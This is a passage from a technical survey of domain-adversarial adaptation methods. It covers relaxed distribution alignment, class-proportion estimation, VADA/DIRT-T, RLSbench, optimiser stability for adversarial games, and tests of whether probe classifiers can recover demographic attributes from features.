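In Shu and colleagues' experiments, DANN helped substantially on three tasks, made little difference on three and did serious harm on one. They chose settings for each task using 1,000 labelled target images, which a real user would not have. DANN lost 14 points from SVHN to MNIST, whereas Ganin and colleagues had gained 19 on the same pair. It gained almost 20 from MNIST to SVHN, which Ganin and colleagues had reported as a failure. The method's success therefore depends on the network and the preprocessing as well as on the domains.

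MNIST-M is the best evidence that useful invariant features exist. Johansson and colleagues base this point on the earlier gains from adaptation, which would be hard to explain if no shared features predicted the digit. The 94.6% accuracy in the table also supports it. The best joint error $\lambda^*$ for the trained network's features cannot exceed the network's own joint error, so it is at most about 6% if the network also classifies MNIST almost perfectly. But calculating this bound requires target labels. The four-quadrant example also contains a useful invariant feature, and nothing in its training data distinguishes that feature from the useless one.

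### Measuring both kinds of shift with target labels

Later theory has tried to keep both kinds of shift in view. Chen and Xia proved a bound with one term for the change in inputs and another for the change in labels:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+L_hL'_\ell\,S_{cov}+L_\ell\,S_{con}$$

The terms come from a pairing of source inputs with target inputs that minimises the average distance within a pair, as in the Wasserstein distance. A small penalty favours spread-out pairings and ensures that only one pairing is best. $S_{cov}$ is the resulting distance, including the penalty, and $S_{con}$ is the average difference between the label distributions within a pair. The constants limit how quickly the classifier and the loss can change, so the bound requires a classifier with continuous outputs.

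In the one-variable example, every target input lies to the right of every source input, so all pairings have the same average distance, 2. The penalty then favours pairing at random, so the labels in a pair differ half the time. After the bad alignment, each source feature pairs with a target feature at almost the same value, and the labels almost always differ. With a very small penalty, $S_{cov}$ therefore falls from 2 to about 0, which would look like an improvement to a learner that could measure only $S_{cov}$, while $S_{con}$ rises from 0.5 to about 1.

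Chen and Xia tested their bound on data from a competition to predict how heat-stable mutated enzymes are. They trained a small network on the largest of 180 enzyme families and tested it on each of the other 179. Most of the test errors were just below the bounds, which is unusually close for a bound of this kind. Because $S_{con}$ depends on target labels, the bound can help explain a failure but can't guarantee a classifier's performance on an unlabelled target.

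If some target labels are available, the learner can also use them to choose which features to trust. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) study this for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* Their learner has several candidate feature sets, each of which might relate to the outcome in the same way in both domains, and a predictor trained on the source for each set. The number of target labels it needs to benefit from the best candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and is inversely proportional to the gap in target error between the best candidate and the next.

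The four-quadrant example is the easiest case, although it involves classification instead of regression. The two candidate rules disagree on every target input, so one correct target label is enough to choose between them. Kostin and colleagues prove that when the gap is small, no method can reliably match the better of two candidates with fewer labels than this, even with unlimited source data.

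## 2019–2023: repairs for unequal class proportions

When the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, exactly matching the features forces the classifier to make errors. Several methods therefore keep the discriminator but change what counts as a match.

### Limiting the density ratio

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, showed that exact matching is stricter than necessary. Write $r_S(f)$ and $r_T(f)$ for the error rates at a feature vector $f$ in the two domains. The target error then splits into three parts:

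$$\varepsilon_T = \varepsilon_S + \sum_f p_t(f)\,[r_T(f)-r_S(f)] + \sum_f [p_t(f)-p_s(f)]\,r_S(f)$$

Matching the features makes the last sum zero. But if the classifier makes no source errors, the sum is also zero whenever the source covers every target feature. Wu and colleagues therefore only require that

$$p_t(f)\le(1+\beta)\,p_s(f)\quad\text{for every } f$$

in which case the last sum is at most $\beta\varepsilon_S$. Setting $\beta = 0$ brings back exact matching. With a larger $\beta$, some source features may be rare or absent in the target, much as in the coverage condition of Johansson and colleagues.

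The class whose share grows most determines how large $\beta$ must be. If positives make up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, the ratio is 1.8, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.8. With $\beta = 0.5$, at most 75% of the target could lie among the source positives, so a classifier that is perfect on the source would get at least 15% of the target wrong.

For DANN, the new objective only puts a ceiling on the discriminator's output. With $D$ as the probability it gives to "source", the extractor minimises the label loss plus $\lambda$ times

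$$\max_{D\,\le\,1/(2+\beta)}\;\mathbb{E}_S[\log D(f)]+\mathbb{E}_T[\log(1-D(f))]$$

An unrestricted ideal discriminator outputs $p_s/(p_s+p_t)$, which is at least $1/(2+\beta)$ exactly where the ratio condition holds. The restricted discriminator outputs its ceiling, $1/(2+\beta)$, wherever the condition holds. If the condition holds everywhere, the restricted discriminator's output is constant and the extractor gets no gradient from it. With $\beta = 2$, the ceiling is 0.25, and the output falls below it only where a feature is more than three times as common in the target as in the source.

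A second version keeps only the fraction $1/(1+\beta)$ of source examples in each batch that the discriminator scores as most like target examples. With $\beta = 4$, that is one in five. Wu and colleagues say this procedure is not justified in principle for small batches, but they found it worked well.

### When relaxed alignment is enough

The ratio condition does not constrain the middle sum, so the features of target cats can still fall among those of source dogs. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that the target inputs form connected groups, each with a single label and each overlapping with the source. They also require a continuous extractor that keeps a gap between the features of the two source classes. Under these conditions, zero source error and the ratio condition imply zero target error.

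A continuous function cannot split a connected group across a gap, so every target group must land entirely on one side, and the inputs it shares with the source determine which side. In Wu and colleagues' example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. Because both domains contain medium-sized cats, the large cats land in the correct class. MNIST and MNIST-M have almost no images in common, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Wu and colleagues leave completely separate domains to future work.

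The first test used artificial data with one normal distribution per class. The classes were equal in size in the source and split 10/90 in the target. Source-only training reached 89.4% accuracy and DANN 59.1%, close to the 60% that exact matching allows. With the ceiling on the discriminator and $\beta = 2$, accuracy was 99.9%. At $\beta = 0.5$, which is too small, it averaged 66.0% and varied greatly between runs. The sorting version still reached 99.9% at $\beta = 0.5$, which a perfect source classifier could not do if the ratio condition held exactly.

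For real data, they removed half of the digits from the target:

| Source → target | Target digits | Source-only | DANN | Sorting, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | All | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS → MNIST | All | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

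DANN did worse than source-only training in three of the four cases with missing digits, while the relaxed version did better in all four. But the choice of $\beta$ matters. With $\beta = 1$, which should be enough when half of the classes disappear, the sorting version scored only 49.1% from MNIST to USPS digits 5–9, ten points below source-only training. With all ten digits present, relaxation lowered the USPS-to-MNIST score by six points, and a user can't measure either effect without target labels.

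### Estimating the class proportions

Relaxed alignment needs only an upper limit on how much any class grows. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead estimate the target's class proportions and match the target features to a source with those proportions. They assume generalised label shift, which means that each class has the same distribution of features in both domains:

$$p_S(z\mid y)=p_T(z\mid y)\quad\text{for every class } y$$

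Under ordinary label shift, the inputs in each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is unrealistic when one domain is computer-generated images and the other is photographs. The generalised version requires this only of the learned features $z$. A perfect classifier's output would meet this requirement whatever the class proportions, but so would constant features, so the label loss is still necessary.

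*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) relaxes ordinary label shift in another way. Its method learns from several source domains and allows a certain share of them to be arbitrarily corrupted.

Each class gets a weight $w_y = p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. Target labels would give these weights directly, but under generalised label shift the classifier's mistakes on the source are enough. Suppose the source contains equal numbers of 1s and 7s, and the classifier recognises 90% of the 1s and 80% of the 7s. It labels 34% of the target digits as 1s and 66% as 7s. The source confusion matrix lists how often each prediction occurs together with each true class:

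| | True 1 | True 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Predicted 7 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If the classifier treats each class the same way in both domains, multiplying each column by its class's weight must give the predictions on the target:

$$0.45\,w_1+0.10\,w_7=0.34,\qquad 0.05\,w_1+0.40\,w_7=0.66$$

The solution is $w_1 = 0.4$ and $w_7 = 1.6$. Multiplying these weights by the source shares of 50% gives the true target proportions of 20% and 80%. Counting the predictions alone would give 34% and 66%.

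In matrix form this is $Cw=\mu$, so $w=C^{-1}\mu$. Inverting the matrix amplifies sampling errors, especially when the classifier is poor. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the predicted share of 1s moves the estimated share by 1.4 points. If the classifier recognised only 55% of each class, the same error would move it by 10 points. Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore find the weights that minimise $\lVert\mu-Cw\rVert^2$, while requiring that no weight is negative and that the resulting proportions add up to 1.

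Training starts with all weights at 1. After each pass through the data, the algorithm estimates $C$ and $\mu$ from that pass's predictions and moves the weights halfway to the new solution, here to 0.7 and 1.3. It multiplies the discriminator's loss on each source example by the weight of the example's class. For the label loss, it uses different weights that give every source class equal total influence.

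### When the classifier behaves differently on the target

The equations fail if the classifier's accuracy on a class changes between domains. Suppose it recognises only 60% of the target 7s instead of 80%. With the same true proportions, it labels 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% of the target as 1s. The equations then give weights of 0.86 and 1.14, and estimated proportions of 43% and 57% instead of the true 20% and 80%.

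Such an error can also persist when the weights are re-estimated. If training matches the target features to a source reweighted with these wrong weights, and the classifier makes no errors on the source, the classifier will label 43% of the target as 1s. The next estimate will again be 43%, although at least 23% of the target is now misclassified. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the weights are stable in this situation, but note that stable weights can still be wrong.

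Their bound on the difference between source and target error makes the dependence explicit:

$$|\varepsilon_S-\varepsilon_T|\le\lVert p_S(Y)-p_T(Y)\rVert_1\,\mathrm{BER}_S+2(k-1)\,\Delta_{CE}$$

Here $\mathrm{BER}_S$ is the source error on the worst class, $k$ is the number of classes, and $\Delta_{CE}$ is the largest difference between domains in how often the classifier mistakes one particular class for another. In the example where the estimate was correct, $\Delta_{CE}$ is 0 and the bound is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12 points. The errors are 15% and 18%, a difference of 3 points. When accuracy on 7s falls to 60%, $\Delta_{CE}$ is 0.2 and the bound rises to 52 points, while the actual difference is 19. Like $\lambda^*$, $\Delta_{CE}$ cannot be measured without target labels, which the learner does not have.

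This weakness matters because people use adaptation when a classifier behaves differently on the target domain. The method relies on alignment and the weights to improve each other.

In the experiments this usually worked. On 100 tasks made from MNIST and USPS by removing random digits, weighting improved DANN every time, by 6.55 points on average. The true weights would have gained 8.14. CDAN, which already takes predicted classes into account, improved on 94 of the tasks, by 2.25 points on average. To create larger shifts on other benchmarks, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the source images in half of the classes:

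| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | DANN, estimated weights | DANN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, reduced source | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, reduced source | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Unequal class proportions removed almost all of DANN's advantage, and estimated class weights recovered much of it. Nearly all of the benefit came from weighting the discriminator's loss. On digits with a reduced source, applying the true weights only to that loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while applying them only to the label loss raised it to 84.5%.

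Each score is the highest test accuracy reached during training, which a user could not identify without target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy fell as training went on.

### Keeping decision boundaries away from target examples

Correct proportions alone don't determine which target group belongs to which class. VADA, which Shu and colleagues proposed in 2018, addresses this with the cluster assumption that inputs form dense groups whose members all have the same label. A good decision boundary should therefore run through the sparse regions between groups.

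VADA adds two losses to domain-adversarial training. One is the entropy loss $L_c$, the average entropy of the predicted class probabilities $h(x)$ on target examples. CDAN uses the same measure of uncertainty in its weights. For two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50/50 and 0.06 when they are 99/1. Predictions are uncertain near a class boundary, so lowering this loss pushes the boundary away from target examples.

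A flexible network could also lower the entropy by switching abruptly from one confident answer to another between neighbouring examples. The second loss prevents this by finding the small change $r$ to each input that alters the prediction most, then penalising that alteration:

$$L_v=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x)\,\Vert\,h(x+r)\big)\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. The extractor and label predictor minimise

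$$L_y-\lambda_dL_d+\lambda_sL_v^{S}+\lambda_t\left(L_v^{T}+L_c\right)$$

where the superscripts show which domain supplies the inputs.

DIRT-T is a further stage of training that starts from the VADA network and drops both the source labels and the discriminator. It minimises the two target losses plus a penalty for predictions that move too far from those of an earlier copy of the network, the teacher. The current network becomes the new teacher every 5,000 steps, or every 500 for the simpler MNIST targets. Without the penalty, accuracy when adapting from STL-10 to CIFAR-10 began to fall immediately. This stage does not force the two domains to have equal class proportions, but Shu and colleagues did not test the method with deliberately unequal proportions.

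| Source → target | DANN | VADA without $L_v$ | VADA | VADA, then DIRT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 94.6% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 68.3% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.6% | 66.8% | 73.3% | 76.5% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% |

The gain from SVHN to MNIST is striking because DANN had done worse than source-only training there. The discriminator was not used for three other tasks, where the chosen setting was $\lambda_d = 0$, which switches adversarial alignment off. These tasks were CIFAR-10 to STL-10, STL-10 to CIFAR-10, and recognising activities such as walking or falling from Wi-Fi signals in a different room. On the Wi-Fi task, VADA reached 53.0%, DANN 38.0% and the source-only model 35.7%.

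Low entropy doesn't guarantee correct labels, because a network can assign the wrong label to a whole group of examples with high confidence. When Shu and colleagues adapted from MNIST to SVHN without first rescaling each image's colours, the entropy loss quickly led to a degenerate solution, and they had to leave it out of the VADA stage for that task.

### RLSbench

The papers on these repairs used different datasets, shifts and selection rules. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) compared 13 methods under common rules on 14 datasets of images, text and tables. For each of the 56 pairs of domains in these datasets, they varied the target's class proportions over five levels, from no added shift to a severe one. Two random draws per level gave 560 tasks, for which they trained more than 30,000 models.

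They left the source proportions unchanged, because users can often curate the training data but not the target data, and drew the target proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions. By their formula, if ten classes are equally common at first, two random target examples share a class 10% of the time without a shift and 70% of the time, on average, at the most severe level. They did not use target labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

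Adaptation often helped when the shift in class proportions was not large. On the image datasets, at the most severe level of shift, every adaptation method except Noisy Student, which trains new networks on an earlier network's predictions, did worse on average than source-only training. Averaged over all levels of shift, DANN did worse than source-only training on five of the 11 image datasets and all three non-image datasets.

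Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

1. Resample the source so that all classes are equally common. Before each pass through the data, label the target examples with the current network and resample them so that the predicted classes are equally common too.
2. After training, estimate the true target proportions with a version of the confusion-matrix method. Multiply each predicted probability by its class's estimated share, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

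If the network gives a digit a 60% chance of being a 1 and a 40% chance of being a 7, and the target data is 20% 1s and 80% 7s, multiplying each chance by that class's share of the target gives 0.12 and 0.32. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the chances are 27% and 73%, so the prediction changes from 1 to 7.

The table averages over all levels of shift. Camelyon contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from different years.

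| Dataset | Source-only | Source-only, reweighted | DANN | DANN, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | 53.4% | 52.1% | 69.7% | 73.2% |
| Camelyon | 77.0% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 77.5% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| FMoW | 69.0% | 70.3% | 60.1% | 54.5% |
| Average of 11 image datasets | 68.9% | 69.0% | 70.9% | 71.8% |

The corrections often raised the accuracy of adaptation methods by 2 to 10 points under large shifts, and changed it by less than half a point when there was no shift. Averaged over all levels of shift, DANN gained only 0.9 points. Even with both corrections, it was less accurate than the reweighted source-only model on the same five image datasets as before, though the gap was 0.3 points or less on two of them.

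On FMoW, the harm came from resampling, which alone lowered DANN's accuracy to 56.4%, while reweighting alone raised it to 61.6%. Resampling depends on predicted labels, and *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that errors in such labels can accumulate during training. But label errors alone don't seem to explain the drop, since DANN was even less accurate on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, and resampling helped there.

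The class weights of Tachet des Combes and colleagues helped much less in this comparison than in their own. DANN's average accuracy on images was 70.9% without them and 70.8% with them. Garg and colleagues suggest that weighting a loss has little effect on very flexible networks trained for a long time, whereas resampling can still work. The stopping rule may also contribute to the difference. In *RLSbench*, choosing when to stop with target labels instead of source labels changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

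## 2018–2022: unstable training and domain information the discriminator misses

The theory assumes an ideal discriminator, but in practice the features are trained against one that is still learning. As a result, training can cycle or diverge instead of converging, and a new discriminator can still identify the domain from features that fooled the original one.

### Why simultaneous steps spiral outward

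A game with two numbers shows the first problem. One player chooses $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. At $x = y = 0$ neither can gain by moving alone. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1x$$

Starting from (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). For a step size $\eta$, the squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

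$$(x-\eta y)^2 + (y+\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. After 1,000 steps, the pair has circled the equilibrium about 16 times and is about 145 times ($1.01^{500}$) as far from it as at the start. If the steps are a tenth the size and there are ten times as many, the pair makes the same number of turns and the distance still grows, but by only 65%. If $y$ moves after $x$ and uses the new value of $x$, the distance stays bounded, but the pair keeps circling.

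The one-weight network from the section on gradient reversal behaves the same way. Its target example has the feature $w$, its source example has $-w$, and the discriminator gives the correct domain a probability of $\sigma(uw)$ in both cases. For small weights, $\log\sigma(uw)$ is about $-0.693 + uw/2$. The discriminator's updates push $uw$ up, and the extractor's updates push it down.

### A limit on the step size

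Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, treated the method as a game between three players: the feature extractor, the label predictor and the discriminator. They looked for a local Nash equilibrium, a set of weights at which no network can lower its own loss by a small change while the other two stay fixed. This is a weaker condition than the saddle point Ganin and Lempitsky sought, where the extractor and label predictor also cannot lower their loss by changing together. For example, if those two have one weight each and share the loss $\tfrac12(w_1^2+4w_1w_2+w_2^2)$, neither can lower it alone when both weights are zero, but moving together to $w_1=-1$ and $w_2=1$ lowers it from 0 to −1.

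Near an equilibrium, the motion of the weights splits into independent patterns, each described by a complex number $a+ib$. A negative $a$ means that the pattern shrinks, and $b$ gives the speed at which it rotates. Ordinary training on a single loss has no rotation, because the matrix of second derivatives is symmetric. Reversing the discriminator's gradient breaks the symmetry. With infinitely small steps, training still converges if every $a$ is negative. With real steps, Acuna and colleagues derive a limit on the step size for patterns that rotate faster than they shrink:

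$$\eta < \frac{-2a}{b^2-a^2}$$

In the paper's example, $a$ is −3 and $b$ is about 99, so the step size must stay below 0.0006. The paper gives a limit ten times as large, $6.2\times10^{-3}$, but at 0.006 the distance from the equilibrium would grow by about 15% per step.

Their remedy comes from numerical methods for differential equations. Let $v(w)$ be the list of gradients, with each network's gradient taken on its own loss. Heun's method, a second-order Runge–Kutta solver, makes a trial step, computes the gradients again where it ends, and then moves from the original point along the average of the two:

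$$w \leftarrow w - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left[v(w) + v\big(w-\eta v(w)\big)\right]$$

In the game with $xy$, the trial step from (1, 0) ends at (1, 0.1) and the real step ends at (0.995, 0.1). Over 1,000 steps the distance from (0, 0) grows by 1.3% instead of 145-fold. It doesn't shrink, because in this game even infinitely small steps only go in circles.

Acuna and colleagues say that these solvers remove the upper limit on the step size, but this holds only in their approximation, which leaves out higher-order terms. In the example with $a=-3$, Heun's method becomes unstable at step sizes above about 0.0067. This is still eleven times the limit for gradient descent, though Heun's method needs two gradient computations per step.

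They compared optimisers for DANN on MNIST to USPS. Extra-gradient and consensus optimisation are earlier methods designed for games.

| Optimiser | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Extra-gradient | 86.7% |
| Gradient descent | 90.0% |
| Gradient descent with Nesterov momentum | 93.2% |
| Consensus optimisation | 93.8% |
| Heun's method | 95.3% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 95.9% |

Each score is the best from a search over settings, chosen by target accuracy on the same task and with a single random seed. The evidence from VisDA is stronger, because the baseline was carefully tuned and the runs were repeated. Heun's method raised DANN's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.3 points. When f-DAL was combined with a method for handling unequal classes, accuracy reached 76.4% after 10,500 steps with Heun's method, compared with 72.9% after 29,500 steps without it.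 Each step took 1.9 times as long, so total training time would fall by about a third.

The analysis assumes that training starts close to a suitable equilibrium and uses all the data at every step. Acuna and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may fail in practice and is hard to check. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee correct target labels, because the analysis again assumes that the best joint error $\lambda^*$ is negligible.

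### Flat minima for one loss but not the other

*A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training* (Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues, 2022) examines the shape of the losses instead of the solver. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. With a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12kw^2$, moving 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if $k$ is 1 and by 0.5 if $k$ is 100. In ordinary supervised learning, flat minima often go with better accuracy on new data.

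Sharpness-aware minimisation is a way to find them. It moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Rangwani and colleagues applied this to each loss separately, using CDAN to adapt from artworks to clip art in Office-Home:

| Loss with sharpness-aware training | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
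| Neither | 54.3% |
| Label loss | 55.7% |
| Adversarial loss | 51.0% |
| Both | 54.9% |

They attribute the difference to the purpose of the adversarial loss, which is to measure how far apart the domains are. A discriminator trained for flatness told the domains apart less accurately, so the extractor learned from a poorer measurement. They also prove a theorem, but the measured accuracies are better evidence, because the theorem only puts an upper limit on how far a flat discriminator can fall behind in one step and doesn't show that it falls behind at all.

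Flattening only the label loss helped on every benchmark. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Benchmark and network | CDAN | CDAN with flat label loss |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ResNet-50 | 68.4% | 69.5% |
| Office-Home, vision transformer | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| VisDA, ResNet-101 | 80.6% | 82.1% |
| VisDA, vision transformer | 79.6% | 84.5% |

The average gain was 1.8 points across 20 pairs of domains from DomainNet. Rangwani and colleagues also compared general smoothing methods on four Office-Home tasks. Sharpness-aware training of the whole objective averaged 59.7%, while smoothing only the label loss averaged 61.6%. They report a baseline average of 59.2%, but the four baseline scores average 59.8%, so smoothing the whole objective did not help.

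With ResNet-50, the CDAN baseline scored 68.4% on Office-Home, 4.6 points above the 63.8% that Long and colleagues had reported for the same method. Rangwani and colleagues attribute the difference to batch normalisation inside the discriminator. By comparison, the flat label loss added 1.1 points.

Both papers help explain why most work in this area uses stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Rangwani and colleagues found that Adam reached sharper minima and higher target errors. In the digit experiments of Acuna and colleagues, Adam diverged at step sizes above 0.001.

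### What practitioners adjust

Most users keep their usual optimiser and change a few settings, such as the weight $\lambda$, the size of the discriminator and the number of discriminator updates per extractor update. If $\lambda$ is too high, the adversarial loss can outweigh the label loss. A larger discriminator can detect more differences between domains, but using one doesn't reliably leave less domain information in the features. Updating the discriminator several times per extractor update keeps it closer to its optimum, but under gradient reversal a nearly perfect discriminator gives the extractor almost no gradient.

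Gradient clipping limits how much unusual examples can disrupt training. Jung and Kim (2020), in *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS*, used gradient reversal in a speech synthesiser so that its text features would not depend on who was speaking. They clipped gradients larger than 0.1 because earlier work had found that outliers in the speaker classifier could destabilise the text encoder. They kept $\lambda$ at 1 and gave the classifier one hidden layer of 256 units.

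Such adjustments don't always succeed. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing demographic bias from text classifiers, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be a practical baseline.

### A discriminator at chance and a new one that succeeds

In the one-weight network, the discriminator performs at chance whenever its weight $u$ is zero, whatever $w$ is. As the two weights circle the equilibrium, $u$ passes through zero when $w$ is largest in magnitude and the domains are furthest apart. For half of each cycle, $u$ and $w$ have opposite signs and the discriminator gets every example wrong. Its accuracy averages 50% over a cycle, but a new classifier trained on the features at almost any moment would separate the domains perfectly.

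Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a milder version of this in real networks. For fairness, they wanted a tweet classifier to ignore the author's race, gender or age. The demographic groups serve as the domains, and both groups have main-task labels. One main task was to predict whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, and the other was whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels were predicted automatically from the author's location and words, so they are closely tied to dialect.

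They trained a recurrent network with a gradient reversal layer on about 160,000 tweets. They then froze it and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the attribute from its features. The attacker had the same architecture as the discriminator and used the same training tweets. The two groups were the same size, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Main task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
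|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first row, the discriminator's own accuracy was 49.0%. Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in that case, but only about a sixth for gender. The attacker's 56.0% accuracy corresponds to a proxy A-distance of 0.24, whereas the discriminator's accuracy would give a distance of about zero.

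Beyond the 10,000 tweets used for these tests, an attacker also recovered race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg suspect that rare words are the cause, because they are often used mainly by one group and get few updates during training. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly did contain rarer words than the ones they could only guess.

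### Larger and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the discriminator. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% the attacker's accuracy was. The rows for size and weight show the best of several settings, so they overstate how well those methods work.

| Adversary | Sentiment, race | Mentions, gender | Mentions, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
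| One, 300 hidden units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, 500 to 8,000 hidden units | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| One, other values of λ from 0.5 to 5 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Five, with different starting weights | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Five adversaries gave the lowest leakage for race and gender, but no method eliminated it, and the best discriminator size and adversarial weight differed between tasks. For age, a discriminator with 5,000 hidden units left 10.2 points of leakage, more than ordinary training did. Strengthening the adversary also made training less stable. At $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be learned. Restarting the discriminator at intervals, or training it before reversing its gradient, did not help.

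Leakage was worse when the attribute was correlated with the main task. In a version of the sentiment data where the groups had very different shares of positive tweets, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% after ordinary training and 60.6% after adversarial training. Using five adversaries lowered the 60.6% to 58.6%, while every larger discriminator raised it.

### Does the leakage carry over to new data?

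In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) followed up on the earlier work by testing whether what the attackers for age and gender had learned applied to other text. They trained attackers on the original tweets. After adversarial training, accuracy on held-out tweets by different authors from the same collection was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On hotel reviews and other social media posts, it was between 48% and 51%, with the main exception being age in blogs, at 55.1%.

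The attackers also failed to transfer when the features came from ordinary training. Accuracy for age fell from 67.9% on the held-out tweets to about 51% or less on blogs, reviews and social media. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample, and that the original tests did not show a bias that would affect new text. They did not repeat the experiments on race, where the leakage had been largest.

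Their test depends on the cue staying the same across collections. A new attacker trained on hotel reviews might find other cues in the same features. In domain adaptation, researchers usually want to know whether the features separate two particular domains, so held-out examples from those domains are the right test. Transfer to other collections matters for a broader claim, such as that a network encodes gender in general.

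### Limiting information without an adversary

A discriminator's loss gives only a lower bound on how much domain information the features contain. This information is measured by the mutual information $I(z,c)$, the amount by which the features $z$ reduce uncertainty about the domain $c$. With equal numbers of examples from two domains, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the domains' feature distributions. The best possible loss without the features is then $\log 2$, or 0.693, so an average loss of 0.690 means that the features hold at least 0.003 nats of domain information. If a new classifier trained on the same features reaches a loss of 0.500, they hold at least 0.193 nats. Adversarial training lowers the bound given by its own discriminator, which can be small even when the features hold much more domain information.

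Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, proposed minimising an upper bound instead:

$$I(z,c)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,q(z)\big)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x\mid z,c)\right]-H(x\mid c)$$

Their encoder adds random noise, so each input $x$ has a distribution of features $q(z\mid x)$, and $q(z)$ is the average of these distributions over all inputs. The first term grows with the amount of information the features retain about the input. The second is the error of a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features and the domain label. The third is a constant. Because the decoder already receives the domain label, storing the domain in the features raises the first term without reducing the second. Training therefore discourages the encoder from storing the domain, without requiring an adversarial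 network.

They tested the method on US census records of 45,222 people. The task was to answer a yes-or-no question about finances, and the attribute to hide was gender. After training each method, they trained new classifiers to recover gender. Always guessing the larger group would be right 67.5% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy on the task | New classifier's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
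| Adversarial training | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Upper bound on information | 84.2% | 77.6% |

The upper bound clearly reduced leakage without lowering accuracy, but a classifier could still predict gender ten points better than guessing. The variational fair autoencoder, which uses maximum mean discrepancy instead of an adversary, leaked almost as much as adversarial training, so avoiding an adversary isn't enough on its own. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage originally reported for the adversarial method. They say they may have built a stronger attacker. They also say the encoder and its adversary seemed to get stuck, with the adversary doing badly while a new classifier easily recovered gender.

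### Auditing with new classifiers

The discriminator's final accuracy measures only how well that discriminator could identify the domain at the end of training. An audit freezes the feature extractor, discards the discriminator and trains new classifiers to predict the domain from the features. These classifiers should be tested on new examples, and all examples from the same person should be on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a classifier may recognise the person instead of the domain.

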